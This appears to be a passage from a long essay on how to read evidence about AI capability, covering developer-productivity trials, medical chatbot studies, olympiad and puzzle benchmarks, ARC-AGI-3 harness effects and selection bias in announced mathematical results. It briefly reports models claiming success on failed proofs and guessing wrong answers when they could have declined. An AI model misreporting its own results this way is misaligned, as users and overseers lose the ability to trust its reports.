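The slowdown itself applied to a narrow case. These people knew their projects intimately, so an assistant had little to tell them, and the models date from early 2025, when METR's time horizon was about an hour. METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, and published the estimates in February 2026:

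| Programmers | Trial | Change in time taken when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original 16 | February to June 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Ten of the 16 who returned | From August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new recruits | From August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the new intervals include zero, and METR (2026) calls its own data an unreliable signal, so the results don't prove an 18% gain in productivity, though some people read them that way. The blog post *METR's developer productivity research* correctly objects that METR never said they did.

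METR's trial had problems because programmers had come to dislike working without AI. Some refused to take part, though METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part withheld some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

Suppose a programmer has 100 one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for 40 of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI saves 20 hours out of 100, or 20%. If the programmer keeps half of those 40 out of the trial, the trial covers 80 tasks and measures a saving of 10 hours, or 12.5%. The more AI helps with particular tasks, the more of the benefit the trial misses.

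METR therefore thinks that its estimates probably understate the gain, and that AI sped programmers up more in early 2026 than a year before. That seems likely, but the programmers' reluctance to give up AI is weak evidence for it, because people in the first trial were also sure that AI saved them time when it had slowed them down. Timing tasks has also become harder, since many programmers now work on something else while an AI agent runs. The slowdown in the first trial no longer describes current tools, and there is no trustworthy figure to replace it.

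### When the user is not an expert

Most people who ask a chatbot about their health can't recognize a wrong answer the way experienced programmers can recognize wrong code, and they may not know which facts to give the chatbot.

A team led from the University of Oxford tested this on 1,298 people in the United Kingdom and published the results in Nature Medicine as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). The first author, Andrew Bean, also led the review of 445 benchmarks. Participants read a description of a medical situation and had to say what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, which could use any source.

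When the researchers gave the descriptions directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35% of cases. The models alone chose the right care 56% of the time, and their users less than 45%. On both measures, the users did no better than the control group.

Users often left out details that the model needed, and when a model did mention the right condition, they did not always pick it out from the other suggestions. These failures should not simply be blamed on users, because drawing out the facts and making sure the patient takes in the important point are part of a doctor's job, and a product for the public has to work with the questions people ask.

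All three models date from 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about a chatbot of late 2026, which may well ask better questions. The design is still useful. It compares a model alone, people with the model, and people without it, and a company that wants to claim its new model gives the public expert medical help could run the same comparison.

Laboratory work adds another difficulty because a person has to carry out the advice by hand. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomized trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. One group could use mid-2025 AI models and the internet, while the other had only the internet. Participants with AI were no more likely to finish the whole sequence of work, though they did slightly better on most of the steps.

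The trial is good evidence against a very large benefit from those models. It can't rule out a moderate one, because so few people in either group finished everything, only a few percent, that even a real difference would be hard to detect. The models may have been able to provide the answers these novices needed, but written instructions don't supply manual skill or the experience to notice that a sample looks wrong.

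### Guesses and rare failures

A professional who doesn't know something is supposed to say so. Artificial Analysis tests whether models do the equivalent with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions. It counts how often a model gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer, out of all the questions the model failed to answer correctly. In fall 2026 the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, both at maximum effort. It was 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

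To a user, what matters is how many of the answers a model does give are wrong. If a model knows a share *a* of the answers and guesses wrongly at a rate *h* on the rest, that proportion is

(1 − *a*)*h* / (*a* + (1 − *a*)*h*).

An ordinary accuracy score would rank two models equal if each knew half the answers, even if one guessed far more often when it didn't know. With a guessing rate *h* of 59%, 37% of the answers a model gives will be wrong, compared with under 4% when *h* is 4%. The guessing rate can also mislead by itself, since a model that refused every question would have a rate of zero and be useless.

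A similar problem affects the time horizon, which describes tasks that a model fails half the time. Few employers would accept that from a member of staff. How much shorter the tasks must be for a model to become dependable is uncertain, but a simple assumption gives an idea. If a model is equally likely to go wrong in each hour's worth of a task, its chance of completing a task that takes a person *t* hours is

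(1/2)^(*t*/27)

for a time horizon of 27 hours. The chance reaches 90% for tasks of about four hours, and 99% only for tasks of about 23 minutes. Real failures don't follow this pattern exactly. A model may fail some kinds of task every time and others almost never, and a user who learned which were which could trust it with much longer ones.

METR doesn't publish a 99% time horizon, because measuring it would take many more tasks, and very short ones. To be 95% confident that a model fails less than 1% of the time, a tester would need about 300 successes in a row, while Epoch AI's October round had 11 tasks.

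## How tests of AI's limits can mislead

Epoch AI's finding that no model met its standard for employees is a fair reply to anyone who calls AI "PhD-level". It will become an understatement if people keep repeating it after the models have improved, or treat it as proof that AI can never do such work. Several good tests have already been misread this way. Their results were mostly right when published, but readers, and sometimes the testers themselves, mistook a low score for a lasting limit.

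### Proofs at the US olympiad

In early 2025 the best models did about as well as top human contestants on the AIME, an exam that counts only final answers. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these models could also write proofs. The team used the six problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, for which students qualify through the AIME. They began testing within hours of the problems' release, before they could get into any training data. Each model tried every problem four times. Graders with olympiad experience marked each proof out of seven, so a perfect total was 42.

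The first six models earned between 2% and 5% of the points. They almost always claimed success, whereas human contestants usually know when they have failed. The team concluded that language models were "still far from capable of rigorous olympiad-level reasoning" and suspected that a common training method was not enough for such precise work.

Scores were already rising when the team revised the paper. Gemini 2.5 Pro got about 25%, and an updated DeepSeek-R1 got 30%, about six times the original version's score. The updated R1 came out after the problems were public, so contamination could explain some of its gain. In July 2025 Google DeepMind announced that an advanced version of Gemini had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which also requires full proofs. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) cites that announcement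 and a paper whose title includes the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro itself is capable of winning gold. If that claim is right, part of the improvement came from getting more out of an existing model.

Petrov and colleagues corrected an overclaim, since a high AIME score was very weak evidence that a model could write a proof. Their warning about confident but wrong proofs still holds, and First Proof's referees found the same problem a year later. But their verdict on "current" models was out of date within four months, and anyone who repeated it that autumn without the date was understating what models could do.

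### Larger and larger puzzles

Researchers at Apple drew a broader conclusion from a narrower test. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave four puzzles to models that reason at length before answering, and made each puzzle harder step by step. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing any disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 and eight need 255.

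Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks. At seven or eight disks the models began to fail, and beyond that their accuracy fell to about zero. Near this point they also reasoned for less time, though they had plenty of token budget left. Giving the models the solution method in the prompt, so that they only had to follow it, did not help.

The critic Gary Marcus wrote in a newspaper that the paper was "all but eviscerating the popular notion" that such models can reason reliably (Marcus, *When billion-dollar AIs break down over puzzles a child can do*). Willison thought the paper got far more attention than it deserved, because its title appealed to people who already considered language models overhyped.

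Some of the tasks were faulty. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply that Claude Opus largely wrote, pointed out that each move takes about ten tokens to write down. Most of the models had 64,000 tokens, which is enough for the 4,095 moves needed for 12 disks but not for the 8,191 needed for 13, and Apple tested even larger puzzles. In another puzzle, pairs of actors and agents cross a river, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is there too. This is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, but Apple's test included such cases. It gave the models no credit when they didn't solve them, just as models lost points on FrontierMath when the answer key was wrong.

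In a small number of trials, Lawsen also asked several models for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, and nearly all the programs worked. This is good evidence that the models knew the method, but not that they could carry it out themselves move by move, since programs for the puzzle are standard textbook material.

Shojaee and colleagues then dropped the impossible crossings and the towers with more than 12 disks, and the main result held. Writing out the 255 moves for eight disks takes about 2,550 tokens, or 4% of the budget, but the models typically made their first mistake around move 40. Lawsen accepts that the models failed well before reaching the token limit, but thinks they were cutting long answers short, which doesn't explain a wrong move early in the list.

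A replication partly supports both sides. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, so that the length of the answer no longer mattered. The model still had trouble at around eight disks. But in the river puzzle it easily handled 100 pairs with a boat for four, a version that is long but repetitive. It had much more trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three.

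How much a collapse at eight disks matters depends on what causes it. Suppose that a model gets each move right with probability 99%, whatever the size of the tower. Its chance of a flawless solution is

0.99^(2ⁿ − 1),

which is 73% for five disks, 8% for eight and 0.003% for ten. The curve looks like a sudden loss of reasoning, yet the model is just as good at each move as before. This can't be the whole explanation, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet went wrong before move 50 with 12 disks but got past move 100 with ten. Still, a drop to zero on a task that allows no mistakes is weak evidence of a barrier to reasoning, especially when real work usually lets people check and correct themselves.

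The choice of models also affected the results. Apple mostly used models whose reasoning it could read, which made sense for studying how models reason but excluded some of the strongest. The paper's main models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, all of which had scored under 5% on the US olympiad. The full o3 scored ten times as many points there as o3-mini. In the river puzzle with a two-person boat, Apple's models mostly failed from three pairs onward, but Gemini 2.5 Pro had little difficulty with that boat.

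One useful finding from *The Illusion of Thinking* still holds for early 2025: reasoning models could not reliably carry out a long, simple procedure by hand, even when given the instructions. The paper also suggested that current approaches might be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". Its puzzles could not establish that, and what models have done since makes the suggestion a poor guide. By November 2026, the best public models completed half of METR's software tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours, though they had tools and could fix their mistakes.

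### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games that test how quickly a player can make sense of something new. The player sees a grid of colored cells and has a few controls, but gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people can solve 100% of the games, while the best models scored between 0.1% and 0.5% at launch in March 2026.

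These percentages measure different things. "100%" means that for every game, at least two of the ten people who tried it finished all the levels. A model's score depends on how many actions it needs. If a typical successful player finishes a level in *h* actions and the model takes *a*, the model's score for that level is

(h/a)²,

up to a small bonus for beating the human figure. A model that needs twice as many actions gets 25%. By this formula people don't score 100% either. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would get 48% on the public games.

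The early scores were still very low. Later levels count for more, and in a five-level game the first is worth a fifteenth of the total. A model that finished only the first level of every such game, at human speed, would score 6.7%. Scores of 0.5% or less therefore mean that the models made very little progress, not just that they were slow.

Part of the trouble was that the test setup didn't draw out all the model could do. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* reported that the official setup discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after each action, and also discarded its oldest moves once the record of the game grew long enough. The model could still see its recent moves and a few notes, but not the thinking behind them. When OpenAI let the model keep its reasoning and summarized old material instead of deleting it, its score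 on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores, and the public games are easier than the private ones. The foundation also had a good reason for its rule. It had found that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on one game by itself and 97.1% with a harness that researchers had built for such games. On another game, the model scored 0% either way. A score like 97.1% mostly measures the ingenuity of the people who built the harness. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports the foundation's reply that using the same setup for every company keeps comparisons fair.

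But OpenAI's two settings contain no hints about the games, and its customers use them every day. In September the foundation tested GPT-6 Astra on the private games in both ways. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores:

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Setup adapted to OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

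At low effort, the choice of setup changed the same model's score on the same games by 80 points. The foundation now publishes both figures, which for GPT-6.2 Astra in November were 70.3% and 100%. Faisal (2026) also notes in *ARC Prize 2026* that the model needed the adapted setup to get the perfect score.

Even if better elicitation had tripled the March models' score of 0.5%, they would have reached only 1.5%. Most of the rise since then came from better models, as shown by scores in the standard setup, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%.

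Astra's launch led to one claim that overstated the model's ability and another that understated it, both based on the same table. OpenAI declared the era of artificial general intelligence based on the 99.9% score, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The foundation had said from the start that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals. But the article's headline is also wrong to credit the harness instead of the model, because the adapted setup let Astra keep thoughts that the model itself had produced.

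### Questions chosen because models fail them

The low scores at launch were also partly intended. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) says that every version of the test aims to be "easy for humans, hard for AI". When models master one version, the foundation releases a harder one. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that o3 scored 3% on the test of that name in May 2025. By December 2026, four competition teams had passed 85% on it, and ARC-AGI-3 had replaced it as the hard test. Anyone who looks only at the newest version soon after its release will therefore find that AI does badly each time, however much the models have improved.

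Screening individual questions has an even stronger effect. Suppose model A can answer 90 of 100 questions and model B only 10. If the organizers remove every question A can answer, 10 remain and A scores 0%. If they instead remove every question B can answer, 90 remain and B scores 0%. The score no longer depends on ability, because the procedure forces it to zero for whichever model is used to screen the questions.

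The screening also distorts comparisons with other models. Suppose model C can also answer 90 of the original questions, but its failures are unrelated to A's. C will answer about nine of the ten questions that A failed, so it will score about 90% on the screened test while A scores 0%, though they are equally good.

In practice, screening doesn't remove every question that models can answer, so Humanity's Last Exam started with scores slightly above zero. Screening is a reasonable way to build a test that will stay useful for a while. Readers can learn something from the rise in later models' scores, but almost nothing from the starting scores about how much AI knew.

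### "C–" and "Humans outperform AI"

Headlines about First Proof's June 2026 round made AI's results sound worse than they were. Howlett's article in Scientific American said AI had scored a "C–", and Castelvecchi's was titled "Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test". The best system had solved six or seven out of ten unpublished research problems in 24 hours without human help.

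The arithmetic is fair, since a C– usually means about 70%, but the grade misleadingly suggests a mediocre student who has learned 70% of the course. These problems came from ten different areas of mathematics, and some had taken specialists weeks or months. A mathematics professor given a day to solve all ten could easily get an F, though nobody knows what the grade would be.

First Proof accepted only problems that their authors had already solved, so people were certain to get full marks. Each author had worked on a single problem in their own specialty, with no deadline. The claim that "humans outperform AI" is therefore true only in the sense that people had solved all ten problems and no AI system had. A fair contest, which First Proof did not run, would give mathematicians ten problems they had not chosen.

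Both articles disclosed this. Howlett described the systems as useful but deeply flawed assistants for mathematicians and explained that the organizers had allowed only publicly available models. Readers who saw only the headline would have missed that restriction, and its effect can be large. In the February round, the best public models proved two of the ten lemmas on their own, and outsiders who built harnesses around such models proved one more. When the systems of OpenAI and Google were included, as many as eight were solved at least in part (Howlett (2026), in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*). Human help, which OpenAI admitted and Google denied, may explain part of the difference. Even so, a headline that week could have reported that AI solved either three or eight of the ten problems.

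### How quickly results age

Even a flawless test goes out of date, and lately this has happened faster than most research reaches print.

| Test | Early result | Later result | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad proofs | 2% to 5% for the first six models, March 2025 | Gold-medal standard, July 2025 | 4 months |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% for o3, May 2025 | Over 85% for four competition teams, December 2026 | 19 months |
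| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | 0.5% at best, March 2026 | 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 6 months |

The rows are only roughly comparable, since the olympiads were different contests and the ARC-AGI-2 teams built special systems for the task. METR's estimate that time horizons double every 3.6 months gives another idea of the pace. Over a year that is a factor of

2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10.

With a year's delay before publication, a study of software work would then describe models with a tenth of the time horizon of those its first readers can use. The study can still be right about why models fail, but its success rates should be reported in the past tense.

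### What Gary Marcus got right

Marcus's case against language models doesn't depend on the Tower of Hanoi. Since 1998 he has argued that neural networks, the kind of program on which these models are based, do well near the examples they learned from and become unreliable further away. If that is so, a high benchmark score may largely reflect how well the training data covered the benchmark. Companies could then publish one success after another while users kept running into failures in unfamiliar situations, and no list of solved problems would answer the objection. The Apple paper impressed him because classical programs solved the same puzzle around 1957. A system that has really grasped a procedure, on this view, should be able to apply it to eight disks as well as to five. (Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, concedes that networks now generalize somewhat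 better than in 1998, and Marcus, in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, admits that the paper's argument has a weakness.)

A good deal of evidence fits this view. Shojaee and colleagues noticed that people did better on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one, while models did worse, which would be expected if the 2024 exam had leaked into the models' training data. The ARC Prize Foundation found that Gemini 3 Deep Think used the foundation's numbers for the colors while solving one of its older puzzles, even though the prompt had not mentioned them. The foundation concluded that the model's training data contained a lot of ARC material. Marcus also expects models to do best where a computer can check the answer, and Epoch AI's and METR's results on messier work are largely consistent with that.

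ARC-AGI-3 is harder for Marcus to explain. Its designers built the games to be unlike existing ones and kept most of them private, yet Astra, in the adapted setup, needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. This isn't conclusive, because a company can train a model on thousands of similar games. Models have also settled mathematical questions whose answers weren't in anyone's data, though often with known techniques. Marcus can reply that networks are only less reliable far from their training data, which is probably true but rules out much less than his writing about the Apple paper suggested.

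Marcus also sees Astra as support for his long-held view that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world. ARC Prize found that Astra made up a compact notation for each game to record where objects were, how they behaved and what it planned to do. Marcus (2026) calls this extraordinarily vindicating in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*. The finding supports his claim that such models are useful, but it is less clearly evidence against language models, since Astra wrote the notation itself, as text. Marcus complains, reasonably, that outsiders know little about how the system works, and says the key question is how robust the ability is. He also calls Astra "pretty impressive", 15 months after asking whether language models had suffered a knockout.

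### Forecasts that changed

Models' progress on ARC-AGI-3 also surprised its creators. ARC Prize had expected that even a model able to finish the games would need many more actions than a person, but it reports that the leading models did not. François Chollet, who designed the test, had guessed that models would master it in about a year, but it took six months. In a post quoted by the forum user mvkel, Chollet says progress was about twice as fast as he had expected.

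In March 2025, Daniel Litt, a University of Toronto mathematician known for pushing back against hype, bet Tamay Besiroglu that AI would not be able to write first-rate mathematics papers by 2030. According to *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (Besiroglu, 2025), Besiroglu wins if, by March 2030, the best AI can produce number theory papers as good as those published in 2025 by the Annals of Mathematics, a leading journal. The AI must work without detailed mathematical guidance and use at most $100,000 in computing per paper. Litt is the judge. He gave Besiroglu odds of 3 to 1, which makes sense only if he is at least 75% sure that AI will fail.

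After the olympiad results in July 2025, Litt was still cautious. On whether an AI-generated proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon, he wrote "Obviously not," in a passage that Willison (2025) quotes. He noted that contestants spend about an hour and a half on each olympiad problem, while good research takes months or years. But he also wrote that some of the remaining obstacles might soon be overcome, or might have been already. Sixteen months later the proof existed, so his remark, though a fair description of the evidence at the time, would have been a bad basis for a forecast.

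In an interview in early 2026 for Epoch AI's *Epoch After Hours*, Litt said the open problems that AI had solved were about as hard as an easy or middling olympiad question, and doubted that the tools had raised mathematicians' productivity by more than a percent or two. He also warned against judging a problem's difficulty after a model has solved it. Many proofs look easy once somebody has found them, so critics can understate any success by saying that the problem wasn't hard.

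First Proof's opening round in February went better than Litt had expected, he told Howlett. By the end of that month he had changed his mind about the bet. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) reprints his statement: "I now expect to lose this bet." He explained that his expectations had shifted slowly over the past year. The bet runs until March 2030. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't settle it, because Levent Alpöge worked on that proof with Claude, and the terms require the AI to do the mathematics alone.

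## How to weigh a demonstration against a success rate

Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which established that a mathematician and an AI model can together solve one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Estimating how often they would succeed at the next twenty famous problems requires different evidence.

One verified success is enough to show that AI has done something. Epoch AI calls such a result "an existence proof", a term from mathematics. Showing that AI can be relied on to do it requires a success rate on a stated kind of task, which means knowing how many attempts were made.

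A single success is enough to refute the claim that language models cannot solve difficult open problems, just as a single counterexample was enough to refute the Jacobian conjecture. A single failure refutes only the claim that AI always succeeds, which hardly anyone makes.

### What announcements leave out

Terence Tao gave a public lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in 2026 and based the essay *Mathematics in the age of AI* on it. He complains that most of the evidence about AI's ability to do research was not gathered under controlled conditions. Adamczewski and Bloom sort his complaints into four shortcomings and add a fifth:

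- *Reporting bias*: companies announce successes but not failures, so readers cannot calculate a success rate.
- *Undisclosed cost*: readers often don't learn how many attempts or how much computing a result took.
- *Human guidance*: the people using the model may be skilled mathematicians whose prompts steered it toward the solution.
- *Contamination*: much of the solution may already have been in print.
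- *No comparison across models*: different models don't get the same problems, so nobody can tell which is better or when models first became able to solve them.

Contamination is a matter of degree. A model that reproduces a published solution is at one extreme, and a model that combines known results in a new way is closer to the other. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that experts can need some time to decide where a solution belongs on this scale.

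A verified proof is valid despite these gaps. If OpenAI's model had failed at a thousand problems before it disproved the unit distance conjecture, the disproof would still be valid. But those failures would matter to a mathematician deciding whether to pay to run the model on a new problem.

### How many successes luck can produce

Suppose that a model has the same chance *p* of solving each of *N* problems, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that it solves at least one is

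1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If *p*, the chance that a model solves any given problem, is 0.1%, a model given one problem will almost certainly fail. Given 4,000 problems, it has a 98% chance of solving at least one, and on average it will solve four. A company could publish those four solutions without saying anything false, and readers would greatly overestimate the model if they didn't know about the other 3,996 problems.

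The same formula gives the success rate at which a model has an even chance of producing at least one success:

| Problems tried | Success rate needed for an even chance of one or more successes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 7% |
| 100 | 0.7% |
| 4,000 | 0.02% |

One announced success could therefore come from a model that solves every second problem or from one that solves about one in 5,800.

The effect is stronger when problems vary in difficulty, as real ones do. For the same average success rate, a model is more likely to solve at least one problem on a list of mixed difficulty than on a uniform one, because a few of the problems may be easy for it. In repeated attempts at FrontierMath Erdős, GPT-6 Astra disproved one conjecture six times out of six and failed every attempt at dozens of others. If it had a 3% chance on every conjecture, the odds against six successes in a row on that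 one would have been over a billion to one. Astra's score of 3% is the share of the list it solved, and is a poor estimate of its chance on any particular problem.

A large search also produces more false successes. Suppose a checker wrongly accepts one in every 1,000 faulty proofs. If a model with *p* = 0.1% submits a proof for each of 4,000 problems, about four correct proofs and four faulty ones will pass, so about half of the announced results will be wrong. A result picked from thousands of attempts therefore needs a much stricter check, such as the one Lean provides, than the result of a single attempt.

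The numerator can be incomplete too. OpenAI did not say how many problems it had tried when it announced ten results on August 1, 2026. Frank Calegari, a number theorist who blogs as Persiflage, later reported a rumor from San Francisco that the company had tried "something like 500 problems" (Persiflage 2026, *OpenAI, updated*). He thought the figure plausible but did not vouch for the source. Ten out of 500 would be a success rate of 2%. But a commenter had heard that OpenAI also had plenty of unreleased results, and OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* calls the ten "a selection". If both rumors are true, the real rate was higher than 2%.

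### OpenAI's 372 results

OpenAI did disclose the number of attempts when it published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on October 6, grouped into 372 sets of related results. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026) reports that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, which gives a success rate of 9.3%. Torres's article counts 377 results, which hardly changes the rate. Selection cannot explain so many successes, because a model with a 0.1% chance of solving each problem would have solved only about four.

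The meaning of a success rate depends on what counts as a success. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI describes 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. They found complete Lean proofs for 42%.

| What counts as a success | Problems | Share of about 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Any published result | 372 | 9.3% |
| A full solution | about 234 | 5.9% |
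| A result with a complete Lean proof by October 10 | about 156 | 3.9% |

The last row is a poor measure of the model's mathematics, because most results without a Lean proof just haven't been translated into Lean yet. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts the share with formal proofs lower, at about a third. It may refer to the release as it stood on October 6, since OpenAI planned to add more Lean proofs as it obtained them. Translating proofs into Lean has also become much faster. In September, Anthropic's models took 11 days to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and by November 9 the company could do the same in 30 hours. Anyone who quotes the 42% should therefore give its date.

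The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of one wrong sign. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and the other two depended on that manuscript's construction. Leech and colleagues report that another 14 proofs had needed repairs by October 10. If each of those proofs was in a different manuscript, people had found errors in 17 of the 722 manuscripts, or 2.4%, within four days. That is a minimum, because mathematicians had only begun to read the papers.

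Repairs are also normal in human mathematics. When the startup Axiom Math formalized the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof spans tens of thousands of pages by many authors, it found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable. A few repairs are therefore weak evidence that the model is unreliable, though a withdrawal is more serious.

The wrong sign also shows that errors in such a release are not independent. One of the most important results, that no algorithm can decide for every polynomial equation whether it has a solution in fractions, relies on two other new results from the same release. If each of the three arguments independently had a 95% chance of being right, all three would be right only 86% of the time. Most of the papers in a release can therefore be correct even if a single error invalidates several of the most important ones.

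OpenAI addressed some of Tao's other complaints. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. This average covers only the successes. The model tried about 11 problems for each result, so if the failures used as much computing as the successes, the total was about 32 hours per result. The true figure may be higher, because a model can stop as soon as it finds a proof but may keep working on a problem it cannot solve.

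*OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. That makes the release better evidence of what a model can do on its own than the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which a mathematician helped to guide. At least one result was an exception to the usual procedure. It concerned the zeta function, the subject of the Riemann hypothesis, and Leech and colleagues suspect that it took far more than three hours.

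OpenAI did not explain in its announcement how it had chosen the 4,000 problems. The choice matters because solving 9.3% of famous conjectures would be far more impressive than solving 9.3% of questions that few people had tried. Leech and colleagues report that the apparent proofs include 90 of the "top 500" open problems on a list ranked by AI models. The model therefore apparently solved at least 18% of the listed problems it attempted. The ranking is only as good as those models' judgment, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model succeeded mainly on obscure questions.

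The model could not have copied complete solutions to problems that were still open, but it could have used earlier work without crediting it. In *oai-math-revised* (Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026), four mathematicians invite others to help improve the manuscripts, which they say can be hard to understand and can lack citations. Until somebody adds the missing references, readers will have trouble judging how much of each argument is new.

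Outsiders cannot compare the model with others because they have no access to it. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI released summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results, and that an advisory group of mathematicians had asked AI developers to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models. OpenAI replied that it needs such tests to develop better tools. One can agree with the mathematicians and still accept the results as evidence of what the model can do. Tao warns that people sometimes confuse whether a claim about AI is true with whether it is desirable.

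### What ten problems can tell

A complete denominator may still be too small to be of much use. If a system solves six problems out of ten, its success rate on similar problems could easily be 40% or 80%. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of cases. One good method for small tests is the Wilson interval,

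(*r* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *r* is the measured rate, *n* the number of problems and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The simpler formula in many textbooks, *r* ± *z*√(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*), breaks down for small tests. For nine successes out of ten, it gives a range from 71% to an impossible 109%.

| Result | Measured rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
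| Public models, First Proof, February: 2 of 10 | 20% | 6–51% |
| ProofCouncil, First Proof, June: 6 of 10 | 60% | 31–83% |
| ProofCouncil, First Proof, October: 9 of 10 | 90% | 60–98% |
| GPT-6 Astra, FrontierMath Erdős, first run: 2 of 68 | 3% | 1–10% |
| OpenAI's unreleased model, October: 372 of about 4,000 | 9.3% | 8–10% |

ProofCouncil's rise from six to nine could be luck. If it had been equally likely to solve each of the 20 problems and had solved 15 in all, at least nine of those would have been in the October batch about 15% of the time. By the same calculation, a gap as large as the rise from two in February to nine in October would appear by chance only about three times in 1,000. Even ten problems are enough to detect a big change, though part of the change could still come from easier problems or a better harness.

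The interval accounts only for chance in drawing a random sample of problems from a larger collection, and none of these lists was a random sample. Using more problems narrows the interval but doesn't correct for how they were chosen. The interval for OpenAI's 372 results is two percentage points wide, but a different choice of 4,000 problems or a stricter definition of success could have changed the rate by much more.

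A score of zero needs a confidence interval too. In the first run of FrontierMath Erdős, four other models failed on all 68 conjectures, but each could have had a true success rate of up to about 5% on problems of that kind.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Tao writes that every mathematician with a public email address knows the steady stream of supposed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis. It has long been sensible to disbelieve a new one at first. Alpöge's Lean proof overcame that disbelief within a day. By comparison, in 2013 the mathematician Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. He had to fix some problems in the first version, and the argument grew to more than 500 pages. According to Quanta Magazine, it was not formally verified until November 2026.

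People still have to check the formal statement themselves, but in this case that is easy. OpenAI's October release included a weaker result, that the zeta function is never zero where the real part of its input is greater than 7/8. Its Lean statement is nine lines long and uses the library's existing definition of the function. Stating the full hypothesis takes little more. The question of correctness is settled, because a mathematician can read a few lines to find out what is being proved and leave the other 17 million to the computer.

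Checking a proof in Lean does not show who had the ideas. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge says he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The claim that "AI proved the Riemann hypothesis by itself" therefore overstates Claude's role, though Claude was more than a mere assistant. Judging how much it contributed requires the record of their work together, especially of who proposed the main strategy and who noticed when an attempt had gone wrong.

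The proof also does not show what other people could do with the same model. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, Persiflage (2026) considers Alpöge perhaps better than any other individual at getting AI to prove new theorems. Persiflage does not know how much of this comes from skill and how much from better models and more computing, but guesses "surely some of both". Alpöge found his earlier counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture with Claude Fable 5, which was already publicly available, so privileged access to a model is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Skill, a larger computing budget or luck could each account for the rest.

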